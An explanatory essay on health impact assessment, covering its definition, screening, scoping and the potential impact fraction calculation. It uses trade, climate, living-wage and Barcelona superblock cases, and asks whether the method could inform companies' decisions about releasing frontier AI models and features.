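# Applying health impact assessment to decisions about releasing frontier AI

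## What is a health impact assessment, and which AI decisions could it inform?

Health impact assessment (HIA) is a structured way to judge how a proposed decision is likely to affect a population's health, and who will bear the effects, while there is still time to change the decision. Health departments, universities, community groups and consultants carry out HIAs, mostly of non-medical proposals such as housing schemes, transport plans, power stations and oil fields. The premise is that much illness and good health result from decisions made for reasons other than health. Releasing a powerful AI model may be such a decision. Although HIA is an established practice, applying it to AI releases is only a proposal.

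The standard definition of health impact assessment (HIA) comes from a consensus paper that the World Health Organization's European office issued in December 1999, after a meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden. The paper, *Health Impact Assessment*, describes HIA as "a combination of procedures, methods and tools" for judging a policy, programme or project by "its potential effects on the health of a population" and by "the distribution of those effects within the population". According to the National Research Council's *Improving Health in the United States* (2011), this was the first universally accepted definition. Its last clause is important because a scheme can raise average health while making the poorest or the oldest worse off, and an HIA has to report both facts. The National Research Council proposed a longer version for American use, which adds that assessors should consider input from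 stakeholders and recommend ways to monitor and manage the effects.

The definition of "health" is less settled. The Gothenburg paper's annex quotes the WHO constitution's definition, complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, but says this ideal does not lend itself to measurement. It also gives a working alternative, in which better health means less death, disease and disability from detectable disorders, and people feeling healthier. The choice matters for AI. Loneliness, for example, is a health effect in its own right under the broad definition, but counts under the narrower one only if it makes people ill or makes them feel less healthy.

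### Determinants of health

Determinants of health are the social, economic, cultural and environmental conditions that affect health, such as income, housing, work and air quality. A decision can affect health directly, as when a factory releases a toxic gas, or indirectly, by changing one of these conditions.

For example, in 2007 a Boston University group completed an HIA of a Massachusetts programme that helps poor households pay for energy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Massachusetts Low-Income Home Energy Assistance Program* summarises several ways that heating bills can harm children's health. Families who pay more for heat have less to spend on food, so their children eat worse, a trade-off the researchers called "heat or eat". Some families use unsafe heaters, which cause burns and carbon monoxide poisoning. Others can no longer afford decent housing and end up in homes with mould, pests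 and peeling lead paint, which cause asthma and lead poisoning. The subsidy is not labelled a health policy, and a reviewer who looked only for direct physical harm from it would have found none.

### The usual steps

Guides divide the work differently, with anything from five to nine steps, but the content is fairly constant:

1. Screening: assessors decide whether the proposal needs an HIA, which depends on how much it might affect health and on whether findings could arrive in time to be of use.
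2. Scoping: they fix the effects, populations, time span and methods that the assessment will cover.
3. Appraisal: they describe how healthy the affected population is now, then judge the direction, size, likelihood and distribution of the changes that the proposal would bring.
4. Recommendations and reporting: they suggest changes to the proposal that would reduce harm or increase benefit, and publish what they found.
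5. Monitoring and evaluation: they, or others, check whether the decision-maker took the advice, what happened to health afterwards, and whether the exercise was worth doing.

The labels vary between the original documents, which can mislead readers. In the 1999 paper, "appraisal" also means public review of the finished report. The National Research Council calls the third step "assessment", while *Routemap for health impact assessment implementation*, a recent review of how organisations adopt HIA, uses "appraisal" for the third of five steps.

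### Where the method came from

The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Overview & History* traces HIA to environmental impact assessment, efforts to get branches of government outside health to act on the determinants of health, and concern about health inequality.

HIA took its procedure from environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and other countries followed. Health was at first a secondary topic in these studies. In 1983 a report for WHO's European region defined the aim of HIA narrowly, as predicting the extra illness and death that a development would directly cause. It concluded that an independent HIA was not feasible, on the grounds that too many other factors affect death rates to isolate one project's share, and that such uncertain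 figures would be too controversial to publish. Practitioners went ahead anyway, beginning with dams and irrigation schemes that might spread insect-borne disease. The 1983 objection still stands, and it applies at least as strongly to a chatbot.

The second origin, usually called healthy public policy, widened the subject. A 1974 Canadian government report argued that lifestyle and environment shape health alongside medical care. The Ottawa Charter, which an international conference on health promotion adopted in 1986, listed peace, shelter, education, food and income among the prerequisites for health. If so, finance and transport ministries make health policy even when they don't intend to, and someone should tell them how their decisions affect health. British Columbia made an early attempt between 1989 and 1995, when its officials began to build HIA into government and proposed assessing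 all projects, programmes and laws. By 1999 priorities had changed, funding had moved elsewhere, and officials no longer treated the guidelines as mandatory, as the National Research Council recounts.

British work on inequality led HIA practitioners to consider how health effects are distributed across a population. The Black Report of the early 1980s documented the gap in health between social classes, and the Acheson Report of 1998 pointed to HIA as a way to check in advance whether policies would widen such gaps.

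### Neighbouring assessments

Health risk assessment starts from an agent, typically a chemical. The assessor asks what harm it can do, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the agent people are exposed to, and what risk results. HIA starts from a proposal and traces every important route by which it might affect health, for better or worse. A risk assessment often supplies the numbers for one route within an HIA. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in *The Different Types of Health Assessments*, adds that HIAs use a broad idea of health that includes psychological health and general wellbeing.

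Health technology assessment helps a health system decide whether to adopt and pay for a drug, device or surgical procedure. A hospital could commission an assessment before buying an AI tool for reading scans. The method fits poorly with a general chatbot that people consult about their symptoms, because no health system decides whether to adopt the chatbot.

HIA grew out of environmental impact assessment, which follows the same steps and is required by law in many countries. Environmental impact assessments can cover health, but they have often done so thinly. The National Research Council reports a 1998 British Medical Association review of 39 environmental statements in the United Kingdom. Of these, 72% did not list human health in the table of contents, and 49% contained no analysis of possible health effects. Those figures are old, but they show why public health specialists wanted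 a separate assessment for health.

### Estimating health effects is not enough

HIA also differs from ordinary research. Lamprecht and colleagues reviewed the field and found a steep rise in publications about HIA over fifteen years. Most of that growth came from what they called "research-driven HIA", meaning modelling studies and risk calculations that were labelled as HIAs although no decision depended on them. In a response titled *Let's Be Clear*, Kim, Dannenberg and colleagues (2024) reject this category. They argue that an HIA supports a decision before anyone acts on it and ends in recommendations to whoever decides, and that a study of health effects with no such link should be called an impact evaluation or a modelling exercise. In their example, researchers can estimate how climate change has affected health so far, which may be excellent science, but an HIA would take a specific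 proposed climate policy, estimate its likely effects and recommend ways to improve it.

The argument for limiting HIA to pending decisions rests more on HIA's purpose than on the wording of the 1999 definition, which a desk study with no client could satisfy. The early consensus was also somewhat less settled than Kim and colleagues suggest, since the Gothenburg paper endorses retrospective HIA as a source of lessons for later assessments. But the same paper recommends starting HIA early enough to affect critical choices, and the National Research Council's first criterion for an HIA is that it be completed before the decision. Jabot, Romagon and Dardier (2024), in *A New Framework for Monitoring and Evaluating Health Impact Assessment*, also agree with Kim and colleagues. The restriction seems right, mainly because it forces the assessor to specify who is deciding what, and by when.

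It also excludes a lot of work on AI that might look like HIA. A trial of whether chatbot use makes people lonelier could provide evidence for an HIA, but it becomes part of one only when somebody uses it to advise on a particular decision, such as whether to turn on a companion feature for sixteen-year-olds next spring.

Kim and colleagues also note that most HIAs never reach academic journals, because people write them for decision-makers and have little reason to rework them for publication. They add that private-sector HIAs are especially hard to find. A lack of journal articles is therefore weak evidence that AI companies have not done HIAs.

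### Frontier models and release decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, tutoring a child, drafting a contract and discussing a diagnosis. A frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one as more capable models are released.

Governments that use the term "frontier" need a more precise definition. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on the category of a "covered frontier model". As the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials will set the threshold through a classified process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. That threshold makes sense for national security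 but is nearly irrelevant to population health, because the number of people who use a model, their ages and what they use it for probably matter more than its skill at finding software flaws. A model well below the threshold could have a large effect on health if it were built into a popular app for teenagers.

A release decision is a developer's choice to make a model or a new feature available, to whom, and on what conditions. The choices at issue include:

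- launching a model to the general public;
- opening a product to minors, or lowering the minimum age;
- adding memory (so that the model retains details about a user between conversations), a spoken voice, or a companion mode in which it acts as a friend or partner;
- letting a model act on its own, for instance by sending messages, spending money or running programs without a person's approval at each step;
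- publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

These decisions differ in how easily a company can undo them. A company can switch off a voice feature within hours if complaints come in, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For a release of weights, monitoring afterwards is therefore less useful and assessment beforehand is more useful. Decisions about features also look easier to assess with HIA than a full launch, because each changes one thing and has obvious alternatives, such as a later date, a higher age limit, or a setting that is off by default.

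An AI release is harder to assess than a road or a power station. An HIA normally begins with a description of the proposal, and engineers can say roughly how many cars a road will carry. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and users invent many of them after launch. For proposals too broad for close analysis, the WHO Regional Office for Europe suggested a "health impact review", which summarises the largest effects without trying to trace each one to a particular part of the policy. It is doubtful whether such a broad summary would help a company choose between two versions of a product.

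According to the National Research Council, even a rapid HIA, which relies on existing literature, takes weeks to months, and a comprehensive one can take more than a year. By comparison, the executive order's voluntary scheme would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. Developers revise their products every few months or faster, so an HIA started from scratch for each new version would usually finish too late. Any workable scheme would have to reuse most of its analysis from one release to the next.

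The decision-maker is also a private company. That has precedents, since mining and oil associations have published their own HIA guidelines and the World Bank requires HIAs for some projects it finances. But a mine needs a permit or a loan, and whoever grants it can require an assessment and read the result. The US order expressly states that its section on model access does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Outsiders can do HIAs without any formal power, and they do most of those in the United States, but they rely on public plans and timetables, so they cannot screen a product they have not heard of.

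HIA specialists already disagree about how much to ask of companies. In 2010 Krieger and colleagues argued that private projects cannot address every social determinant of health, because most are beyond a company's control, and that an assessment should concentrate on harms the company or government can avoid or reduce. Vohra and colleagues replied that transparency, accountability and a wide scope made HIA worth having. An AI developer could make Krieger's argument about unemployment or the quality of public debate with some justification, but it would be much less convincing about a companion feature that the developer designed and can change.

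The question is whether HIA could improve decisions about releasing frontier models. A convincing yes would require evidence that HIA changes decisions in fields that already use it, and an explanation of when it does. HIA would also have to identify health effects that current pre-release reviews miss, and research on AI and health would have to be good enough to estimate at least the direction and rough size of those effects. The estimates would have to concern the marginal effect, which is the difference one release makes when users could turn to a rival product instead. Someone inside the company would also need both the authority and a reason to change the release in response to the findings. The answer would be no if the estimates were too vague to favour one option over another, or if companies commissioned assessments only after fixing the launch date, even if HIA works well in other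 fields.

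## How does an assessment decide what to examine?

Almost any large decision affects somebody's health, so an HIA team has to make two choices before it studies the evidence in depth. It first decides whether to assess a proposal at all (screening), then which of its effects to examine (scoping). Anything left out at these stages will be missing from the findings, however careful the later work. A company that wanted a reassuring assessment of a new AI product would find it easiest to influence the result at these stages.

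### Screening

Screening forms are usually short. Human Impact Partners' *HIA Screening Worksheet* (2017), a typical American example, first covers whether anyone has proposed a project, plan or policy, and whether there is time for an analysis before the final decision. It then covers which determinants of health the decision might change, what health outcomes could follow, whether health inequities would shift, and how many people would be affected, how strongly and how soon.

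*Health Impact Assessment Guidance for Practitioners* (Douglas, 2016), a guide for Scotland, bases the decision to do an HIA on whether the proposal is likely to affect health, wellbeing or health inequalities, whether there is an opportunity to influence it, whether an HIA would give decision-makers useful information, and whether there are resources to do one. A definite "no" to any of these four questions rules out an HIA. Only the first is about health, so an unsafe proposal can still be screened out because the decision is already final or because nobody has money for the work.

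Different people answer the questions in different places. In Wales, a small group of key stakeholders usually meets for a workshop and goes through a checklist (Green, Williams and Chaundy, 2026, *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) and the HIA Regulations*). The Health Development Agency's *Deciding if a health impact assessment is required (screening for HIA)* describes a different approach, which North Tyneside Council in north-east England tried in the early 2000s. Council officers brought the strategies for their own areas of work, answered 16 questions about social and economic factors, and scored each policy's net effect from −4 to +4. Only a score at either extreme led to further questions.

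That design has two weaknesses. Officers have little reason to give their own strategy a −4, and a net score doesn't show who gains and who loses. A policy that helped homeowners as much as it hurt tenants would score zero and receive no further assessment. An AI developer that screened its own launches this way would have the same problems.

Sometimes screening is enough. When the likely effects and remedies are obvious, Douglas advises assessors to decide who should carry out the recommendations and stop there. The Health Development Agency describes a pilot in which three social landlords each screened one of their own programmes. All three found so much to improve that they saw no need for further assessment.

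Where more work is needed, the assessment is usually called desktop, rapid or comprehensive. A desktop HIA relies on existing evidence. A rapid one often adds a workshop. Green and her co-presenters describe one with 20 participants, held to assess a proposed lung cancer screening programme in Wales. A comprehensive HIA involves wider consultation and a deeper review of the evidence, and Staffordshire County Council's *Health Impact Assessment (HIA)* says it typically takes six months or more. These labels are imprecise, and Ireland's Institute of Public Health warns in *Health Impact Assessment Guidance* that an assessment described as rapid may take many months, and that quick advice can still be thorough.

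Screeners can err by assessing trivial proposals or by missing harmful ones. Assessing a trivial proposal wastes staff time, and everyone can see the mistake afterwards because it produces a report that nobody needed. Missing a harmful one is hard to detect, because people rarely go back to study the proposals that were screened out. This is a reason to use a quick first pass that lets doubtful cases through. Sweden was screening all government policies when the Health Development Agency wrote, and kept the task manageable by doing it at a desk with standard checklists.

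Assessors can also choose projects for practical convenience rather than likely harm. In one East London exercise, researchers read summaries of more than 50 regeneration projects and picked ten that were at an early stage and addressed certain determinants of health. They then chose three, partly according to whether an HIA would still be timely and whether the project had the capacity for one. These criteria were sensible for testing a toolkit, which was the researchers' aim, but they would have excluded a harmful project with overworked staff. The agency also reports an evaluation of completed HIAs in which none of the respondents had taken part in any screening.

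A law that requires assessments removes some of this discretion. Public Health Wales' *Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2026) explains that Welsh public bodies must assess decisions "of a strategic nature" from 6 April 2027. They will still judge for themselves which decisions qualify.

### Scoping

Assessors commonly start scoping with a checklist of determinants and population groups, a workshop, or HIAs of similar proposals. They use these to list possible effects and draw causal pathways, which are chains of steps that link a decision to a change in health. Each arrow in a pathway diagram stands for a claim that someone can check.

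Douglas gives the example of redesigning a park. On the pathway, the park's design affects how much people walk, and walking affects their health. The evidence is strong for the second link but only suggestive for the first. Without the diagram, an assessor could cite the many good studies on walking and leave readers thinking that the case for the redesign was equally strong. The diagram also helps identify where a change to the proposal would do some good.

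Long pathways need particular caution because they can be unlikely even when each link is likely. For example, if a pathway has four links and each has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, the whole pathway has about a 24% chance of holding.

The team also has to set boundaries:

- Populations. Douglas recommends showing how each group would fare, with particular effort to involve people at most risk of poor health and those whose views decision-makers are least likely to hear.
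- The comparison case, meaning what would happen without the proposal, or under another version of it. Without one, the team may blame a proposal for harms that would have occurred anyway.
- Time span. Some harms appear within weeks, and others only after a change of government or a decade of exposure.
- Area. A local scheme may have an obvious boundary, but a trade treaty or an AI model doesn't.
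- The limits of the proposal itself. When the Institute of Public Health assessed a proposed Irish tax on sugary drinks in 2012, its remit covered the tax alone. People it consulted stressed the importance of education and physical activity, but those measures were outside the remit.

By this stage there are usually more pathways than an assessment can study. Under the Institute of Public Health's rule, the assessor keeps a pathway only if its effect is both likely and potentially significant. An effect is likely if it is plausible given the scientific literature, probable in the assessor's professional judgement, and not already dealt with by a committed safeguard. It is potentially significant if the change is important in view of the literature, the population's current health and public health priorities. It is also potentially significant if the change is unacceptable or highly desirable,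 which the assessor judges from consultation responses, regulatory standards and health policy.

Local concern therefore counts only in the second test, so the assessment excludes anything that residents fear but assessors consider improbable. This is a defensible way to concentrate effort, though residents may well see it as a refusal to listen. The exemption for committed safeguards is riskier. A promise to check users' ages, for example, could exclude harm to children from a chatbot's assessment before anyone knew whether the checks worked.

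Douglas gives more weight to severity. Her "significant" impacts include harms that could be severe or irreversible, effects on large numbers of people, effects on people who already have poor health or are socially excluded, and benefits that could improve health more. She also warns against treating poor or insufficient evidence as evidence of no effect. The two guides could therefore lead to different scopes for the same proposal. If a severe harm had a plausible mechanism but few studies behind it, Douglas would count it as significant, while an assessor using the Irish guide would drop it if they did not think it probable.

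In both guides, the scope can change. Public Health Wales' *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) process* advises teams to keep it under review because new information may emerge at later steps.

### A trade treaty

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a free trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Vietnam. The UK finished negotiating its entry on 31 March 2023 and signed on 16 July. Five days before the signing, Public Health Wales, the national public health agency, published an HIA of what membership would mean for Wales. Green, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *The health, well-being and equity impact*, describe the assessment as a high-level strategic overview. They limited it to the Welsh population and considered short-term and longer-term effects.

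Three of the authors explain the method in CITP's *Are Free Trade Agreements Trading Away Our Health?* (2023), a post for the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy. The team combined academic literature, policy documents, stakeholder interviews and workshops with a profile of the Welsh population's health. Another author, the same Margaret Douglas who wrote the Scottish guidance, summarised the results for Scottish readers. Her article is Douglas (2023), in *Making trade agreements work for health*. The two accounts describe these main pathways:

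| What the treaty changes | What could follow | Possible effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| Access to members' markets | More trade and jobs | Better for some groups |
| Tariffs and food standards | Cheaper unhealthy food, lower standards | Poorer diet and nutrition |
| Investors' power to challenge governments | Governments avoid new rules on tobacco, alcohol, food or the environment | More harm from those products and from pollution |
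| Movement of professionals | Health workers arrive, or leave for countries such as Australia | Better or worse access to care |
| Terms affecting research and medicines | New treatments, but higher costs | Better or worse access to medicines |

The least obvious pathway is through lawsuits. The treaty's investor-state dispute settlement mechanism lets foreign investors sue a government over rules they think damage their business. A minister considering a new tobacco law might expect a claim, look at the cost of fighting it, and drop or weaken the law. Public health specialists call this "regulatory chill". More people would then smoke than under the original proposal, and some would become ill.

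This can happen without an investor winning a case or even suing. That makes the pathway plausible but hard to verify, because a law that ministers never propose leaves little evidence. Investors have used such mechanisms to challenge plain cigarette packaging, according to the Trade Justice Movement (2023), a campaign group. But these lawsuits don't prove that governments hold back, and the health effect depends on both.

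Jobs and prices are more familiar routes. Douglas puts the expected economic gain at 0.08% of GDP, which is small, and its effect on health would depend on who received it. Lower tariffs can make food cheaper, which could help poor households, but the assessors worried about lower tariffs on unhealthy products. Health workers could move in either direction. The post by Silva, Green and Petchey lists a larger health and care workforce among the potential benefits, and Douglas lists a loss of NHS staff among the potential harms. The scope needs to include both flows, because including only one would decide in advance whether the assessment found a benefit or a harm.

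The HIA identified several groups as more exposed to harm: poor or otherwise disadvantaged people, the chronically ill, farm workers, health and social care staff, and small business owners and employees. Limiting the assessment to Wales left out people elsewhere. The Trade Justice Movement, for instance, fears that the deal could push small-scale women farmers into competition with large agribusiness.

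The three authors call the health effects "potential rather than actual" and say it remains to be seen whether investors will sue over new public health laws. Public Health Wales was less careful in its press release, *New report identifies potential impacts of CPTPP trade agreement*. The agency wrote that if governments weakened regulations after joining, the agreement "would prevent" them from restoring those regulations. Two months later the three authors wrote that it "may" do so, which better fits the obstacle they describe, a possible legal challenge from other members.

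What an assessment examines depends heavily on the comparison case. The Welsh Government (2023) pointed out that the UK had already signed, or was renegotiating, separate deals with many CPTPP members, including Japan, Australia and Canada, and argued for judging the CPTPP on what it added to those deals. The same reasoning applies to harms. If an existing treaty already let a Canadian company sue over a tobacco law, joining the CPTPP would add little to that risk. An assessor of an AI release would also have to isolate what the release adds to the effects of rival chatbots already available.

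The HIA's timing was poor by the field's standards. The assessors used public information up to June 2023, when the negotiations had ended but the full accession terms were not yet available. One of Douglas's four questions is whether there is an opportunity to influence the proposal, and there was almost no opportunity to influence the text of the treaty. The report could still inform preparations in Wales, later trade negotiations, and scrutiny of the deal before it took effect. The UK has since joined, and the UK Government's *The Welsh economy is set to grow* promotes the access this gives Welsh businesses to 11 economies.

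### Climate change

Climate change is an even wider subject. It isn't a proposal, so a study of its effects on health may fall outside the stricter definition that Kim and colleagues defend. Public Health Wales nevertheless used the HIA process for such a study, partly to inform plans for adapting to climate change. *Determining the Public Health Impact of Climate Change* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team did it.

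An advisory group from government, the environment agency, health services, universities and a sustainability charity oversaw the work. The team used two checklists, one of determinants and one of population groups, to identify possible effects. It then searched for academic and official literature in English from the previous ten years, and two researchers independently screened the results. It interviewed 25 of the 33 people it invited. It also invited 90 people to two workshops, and 33 came. Those who came were mainly people working in relevant fields such as housing, emergency services and planning, along with community representatives.

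The interviews and workshops supplied knowledge of local conditions that international studies lacked. When the team combined the sources, it gave published research and data more weight than participants' accounts. It then rated each effect by intensity, duration and likelihood. For likelihood, "possible" meant plausible but with limited evidence, "probable" meant direct evidence from limited sources, and "confirmed" meant strong direct evidence from many sources. The team rated damage from flooding as confirmed and an effect on suicide as only possible, and it had no evidence of the size of the effect on suicide.

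The team considered its participants representative of all the key groups, although nearly two-thirds of those invited to the workshops did not attend. Its method can alert a government to effects it has overlooked, but gives little help in deciding what to deal with first. The results cover 31 determinants, and for 22 of them the rating for harm is "major" or "moderate/major". No rating is "minimal", although the scale allowed it. The groups listed as "particularly affected" include women, men, urban areas and rural communities, which together cover the whole population.

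### Does scoping depend on the assessor's preferences?

Critics can fairly object that if nearly everything affects health, the assessors' interests will determine what an HIA finds. Some of the evidence supports this objection. The Health Development Agency found that HIAs often began because a local enthusiast championed one or because money was available, and that screening toolkits varied so much that their conclusions might not be comparable.

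The trade HIA also raises the question of prior opinions. Before it appeared, two of its authors had co-written *The CPTPP trade deal is a major threat to public health* (McNamara, Green and colleagues), a medical journal article that called for an HIA of the deal. Experts usually have opinions about their subject, and the HIA did report potential benefits. But Douglas's guidance warns against using an HIA to support a position the assessors already hold, and readers who knew of the article might reasonably have wanted someone else to set the scope.

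Comparing separate assessments gives some idea of how much the choice of team matters. Labonté, Schram and Ruckert (2016), in *The Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement and health*, reviewed the CPTPP's predecessor. They examined access to medicines, governments' freedom to regulate, investor lawsuits, environmental protection and labour rights, and they expected any economic gains to be distributed unequally. These topics overlap considerably with the Welsh list, so the Welsh choices were not idiosyncratic. The overlap is weaker evidence that those choices were neutral, because both teams came from public health and the Welsh team could draw on the earlier work. Economists at a trade ministry might have paid much more attention to wages.

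Some differences between scopes are also justified. *Trade, investment and public health* reports that after the United States withdrew, the remaining countries suspended some of the patent rules that would have delayed cheaper generic drugs. An assessor of the later treaty could reasonably give less weight to such delays.

People in the field answer this objection by saying that assessors should publish their scope, answer to a steering group and follow explicit rules for exclusion. A published scope lets outsiders notice omissions, but it is far more useful if it lists the pathways the team dropped and explains why. A steering group can overrule an assessor's enthusiasms, provided its members disagree with one another. The group for the Irish sugar tax drew on government departments, regulators, civil society and academia, a wider range of interests than most companies would have in a product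 meeting. Explicit rules force assessors to give reasons, although under the Irish rule those reasons still rest on professional judgement. These measures make a biased scope easier to see and challenge, but they don't remove the need for judgement.

Explicit rules also work less well for new products. The Irish test requires an effect to be plausible from the literature and probable in the assessor's judgement, but a feature that nobody has used yet will have almost no literature. An AI developer could follow the rule honestly and still exclude most of what worries people. One possible remedy, which goes beyond the Irish guidance, is to keep any severe or irreversible harm in scope if it has a plausible mechanism, even when no one can yet say it is probable.

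## How are indirect effects on health turned into numbers?

Once scoping has settled which pathways to study, assessors estimate how large each effect would be. Veerman's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment* (2007), divides this into two steps. Assessors first estimate how much a decision would change people's exposure to something that affects health, such as noise, income or fruit. They then estimate how much that change would alter the amount of illness or death. Epidemiology has a standard formula for the second step, but there is none for the first, because predicting how a new road changes traffic takes different specialists from predicting how a subsidy changes the price of apples.

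Assessors need a formula because they can't count the cases directly. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) explains that nothing in a lung tumour shows that smoking caused it, so nobody can find how many deaths an exposure caused by adding up death certificates. If a proposal hasn't been carried out yet, it also hasn't caused any deaths to count.

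### The standard calculation

The calculation needs four inputs:

1. Baseline cases: how many people would develop the disease each year without the proposal.
2. Present exposure: what share of the population is at each level of exposure.
3. Future exposure: what those shares would be if the proposal went ahead.
4. Relative risk: the risk of the disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

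The assessor combines the last three into a potential impact fraction (PIF), the proportional change in cases of a disease that would follow from a stated change in exposure:

PIF = (Σ pᵢRRᵢ − Σ p′ᵢRRᵢ) / Σ pᵢRRᵢ

In this formula, i is a level of exposure, pᵢ is the share of people at that level now, and p′ᵢ is the share at that level after the change. RRᵢ is the relative risk, which is the risk at that level divided by the risk at a reference level, usually no exposure, so it equals 1 at the reference level. Σ means "add up over all levels", so each sum is the population's average relative risk. A positive PIF means fewer cases and a negative one means more.

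*Estimating risk factor attributable burden* uses the name "population attributable fraction" for the same formula, but that term often means the share of cases that would disappear if nobody were exposed. For exposures that vary smoothly, such as grams of fat eaten per day, integrals replace the sums, as in *Contribution of Trans-Fatty Acid Intake to Coronary Heart Disease Burden in Australia*.

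In an invented city, a road scheme would raise the share of residents living with loud traffic noise from 20% to 30%. These residents are 1.5 times as likely as others to develop a certain heart disease, and the city has 10,000 new cases a year. The average relative risk is currently (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 1.5) = 1.10. With the scheme, it would be (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 1.5) = 1.15. The PIF is (1.10 − 1.15) / 1.10, or about −0.045, so the scheme would add about 455 cases a year.

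The answer depends heavily on the relative risk:

| Relative risk | Average risk before | Average risk after | Extra cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 98 |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 192 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 455 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 833 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1,429 |

A small study could easily fail to distinguish a relative risk of 1.1 from one of 1.5, even though a relative risk of 1.5 gives more than four times as many extra cases. The change in exposure matters just as much. If the scheme raised exposure only to 25%, a relative risk of 1.5 would give about 227 extra cases.

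A weak effect on many people can also do more harm than a strong effect on a few, which matters for any product with hundreds of millions of users. With a relative risk of only 1.1, a rise in exposure from 20% to 70% would add about 490 cases.

To compare this heart disease with conditions such as asthma or depression, the assessor converts cases into deaths or into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Suppose a tenth of the 455 people die ten years early, losing 455 years in total. The other 410 or so live for ten years with an illness that researchers weight at 0.1, so each year with it counts as a tenth of a year lost. They lose one healthy year each, which brings the total to about 865 DALYs.

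Counting deaths alone can mislead because a safer policy postpones deaths rather than preventing them forever. Rigaud and colleagues cite a British government committee's estimate that fine-particle pollution in 2008 had an effect on mortality equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths. That same figure could mean a loss of about six months of life per person if pollution contributed to every death that year, or about eleven and a half years per person if it contributed to only 29,000. More elaborate models therefore simulate a population year by year, with and without the proposal, and compare how long people live. These models can also allow for the delay between the road opening and people developing heart disease.

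Most proposals change several exposures at once, and an assessor can't just add up the fractions. If one exposure accounts for 40% of cases and another, independent one for 50%, together they account for 70%, because the second adds only half of the remaining 60%.

### Borrowed exposure-response functions

An exposure-response function, estimated from studies, describes how the risk of a disease changes with the amount of an exposure. The noise example uses the simplest possible function, with two levels. Many functions are straight lines, such as a 2% higher risk of death for every ten extra units of a pollutant. Others are curved, such as the one for exercise, which does the most good for people who start with little of it. An extra daily walk therefore benefits an office worker more than a postman.

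An HIA team almost never produces its own exposure-response function, because that can mean following a large population for years or decades. It borrows one from published research, and often has to choose between a small study of similar people and a large pooled estimate from elsewhere. The team should also check that the original researchers measured the same exposure over a similar range. A function from moderately polluted cities may be a poor guide to the effects in a heavily polluted city.

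The choice of function relating exposure to risk can largely determine the result. Rigaud and colleagues report that estimates of deaths from fine particles in Europe vary by a factor of two depending on which of two large studies supplies the function. They also reproduce an estimate of lung cancer cases from fine particles in France in 2015. Replacing a relative risk of 1.09 per ten micrograms per cubic metre with one of 1.40, also from published research, raised the number of cases by 257%, to 5,232, with a range of 78 to 10,221.

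### A living wage in San Francisco

In 1999 a San Francisco legislator asked the city's public health department for an HIA of a proposed law, according to Community Commons' *San Francisco Living Wage Ordinance*. The law would make city contractors and businesses that leased city property pay at least $11 an hour. Bhatia and Katz (2001), in *Estimation of Health Benefits From a Local Living Wage Ordinance*, describe the calculation, which estimates the law's effect on wages, then on family income, and then on health.

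For the first part they relied on a university's economic analysis, which estimated that 42,118 workers would gain an average of $4,822 a year if full-time and $2,668 if part-time. For the link between income and death they found eight American studies, but only one met all six of their criteria. In that study the risk of death fell with the logarithm of income, so an extra thousand dollars lowered the risk more for a poor family than for a rich one.

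They estimated that the raise would cut the risk of premature death by 6% for men and 4% for women, among full-time workers aged 24 to 44 with a family income of $20,000. The 95% confidence intervals were 3% to 8% for men and 2% to 5% for women. At a family income of $75,000, the reductions were 2% for men and 1% for women. They also predicted fewer days sick in bed, slightly more drinking, and an extra quarter of a year of schooling for the workers' children.

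Only about a third of the affected workers lived in families with incomes below $25,000, so the main figures apply to the poorer minority. Bhatia and Katz report changes in risk but not a total number of deaths. If these men had a death rate of 20 per 10,000 a year (an invented figure), a 6% reduction would prevent about one death per 10,000 men each year.

The weakest assumption, as Bhatia and Katz acknowledge, is that income causes the difference in health, so a raise in adulthood would change it. The mortality study compared people who already had different incomes, and those people may have differed in other ways too, or have carried the effects of a rich or poor childhood. The wage figures are also uncertain, because they came partly from surveys that about a quarter of recipients answered. They had no confidence intervals, so the narrow ranges around the mortality results leave that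 uncertainty out. Bhatia and Katz also left out possible job losses, which they didn't expect in the short term.

Later research supports the direction of the effect. *Effects of non-minimum wages on health*, a review limited to studies that follow people over time or use methods designed to isolate causes, finds that higher wages generally improve health, especially over many years. Lower mortality was among the most consistent results. The review doesn't confirm the 6%, and the timing remains a problem. *Estimation of Potential Deaths Averted From Hypothetical US Income Support Policies*, a more recent modelling study, found that its totals were particularly sensitive to the assumed delay between a rise in income and a fall in deaths.

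### Superblocks in Barcelona

A superblock is a group of city blocks, about 400 metres square in central Barcelona, with through traffic kept to the roads around its edge. The streets inside are mainly for walking, cycling and slow local traffic. In *Changing the urban design of cities for health*, Mueller, Rojas-Rueda and colleagues estimated what would happen if Barcelona built all 503 planned superblocks, when it had built three. They considered 1.3 million adults, among whom they expected 14,893 deaths a year.

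| Pathway | Predicted change | Deaths prevented a year (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide, a gas in exhaust fumes | City average falls from 47.2 to 35.7 micrograms per cubic metre | 291 (0–838) |
| Road noise | City average falls from 54.2 to 51.3 decibels | 163 (83–246) |
| Heat | Air is 1°C cooler | 117 (101–137) |
| Green space, in the central Eixample district only | Rises from 6.5% to 19.6% of the area | 60 (0–119) |
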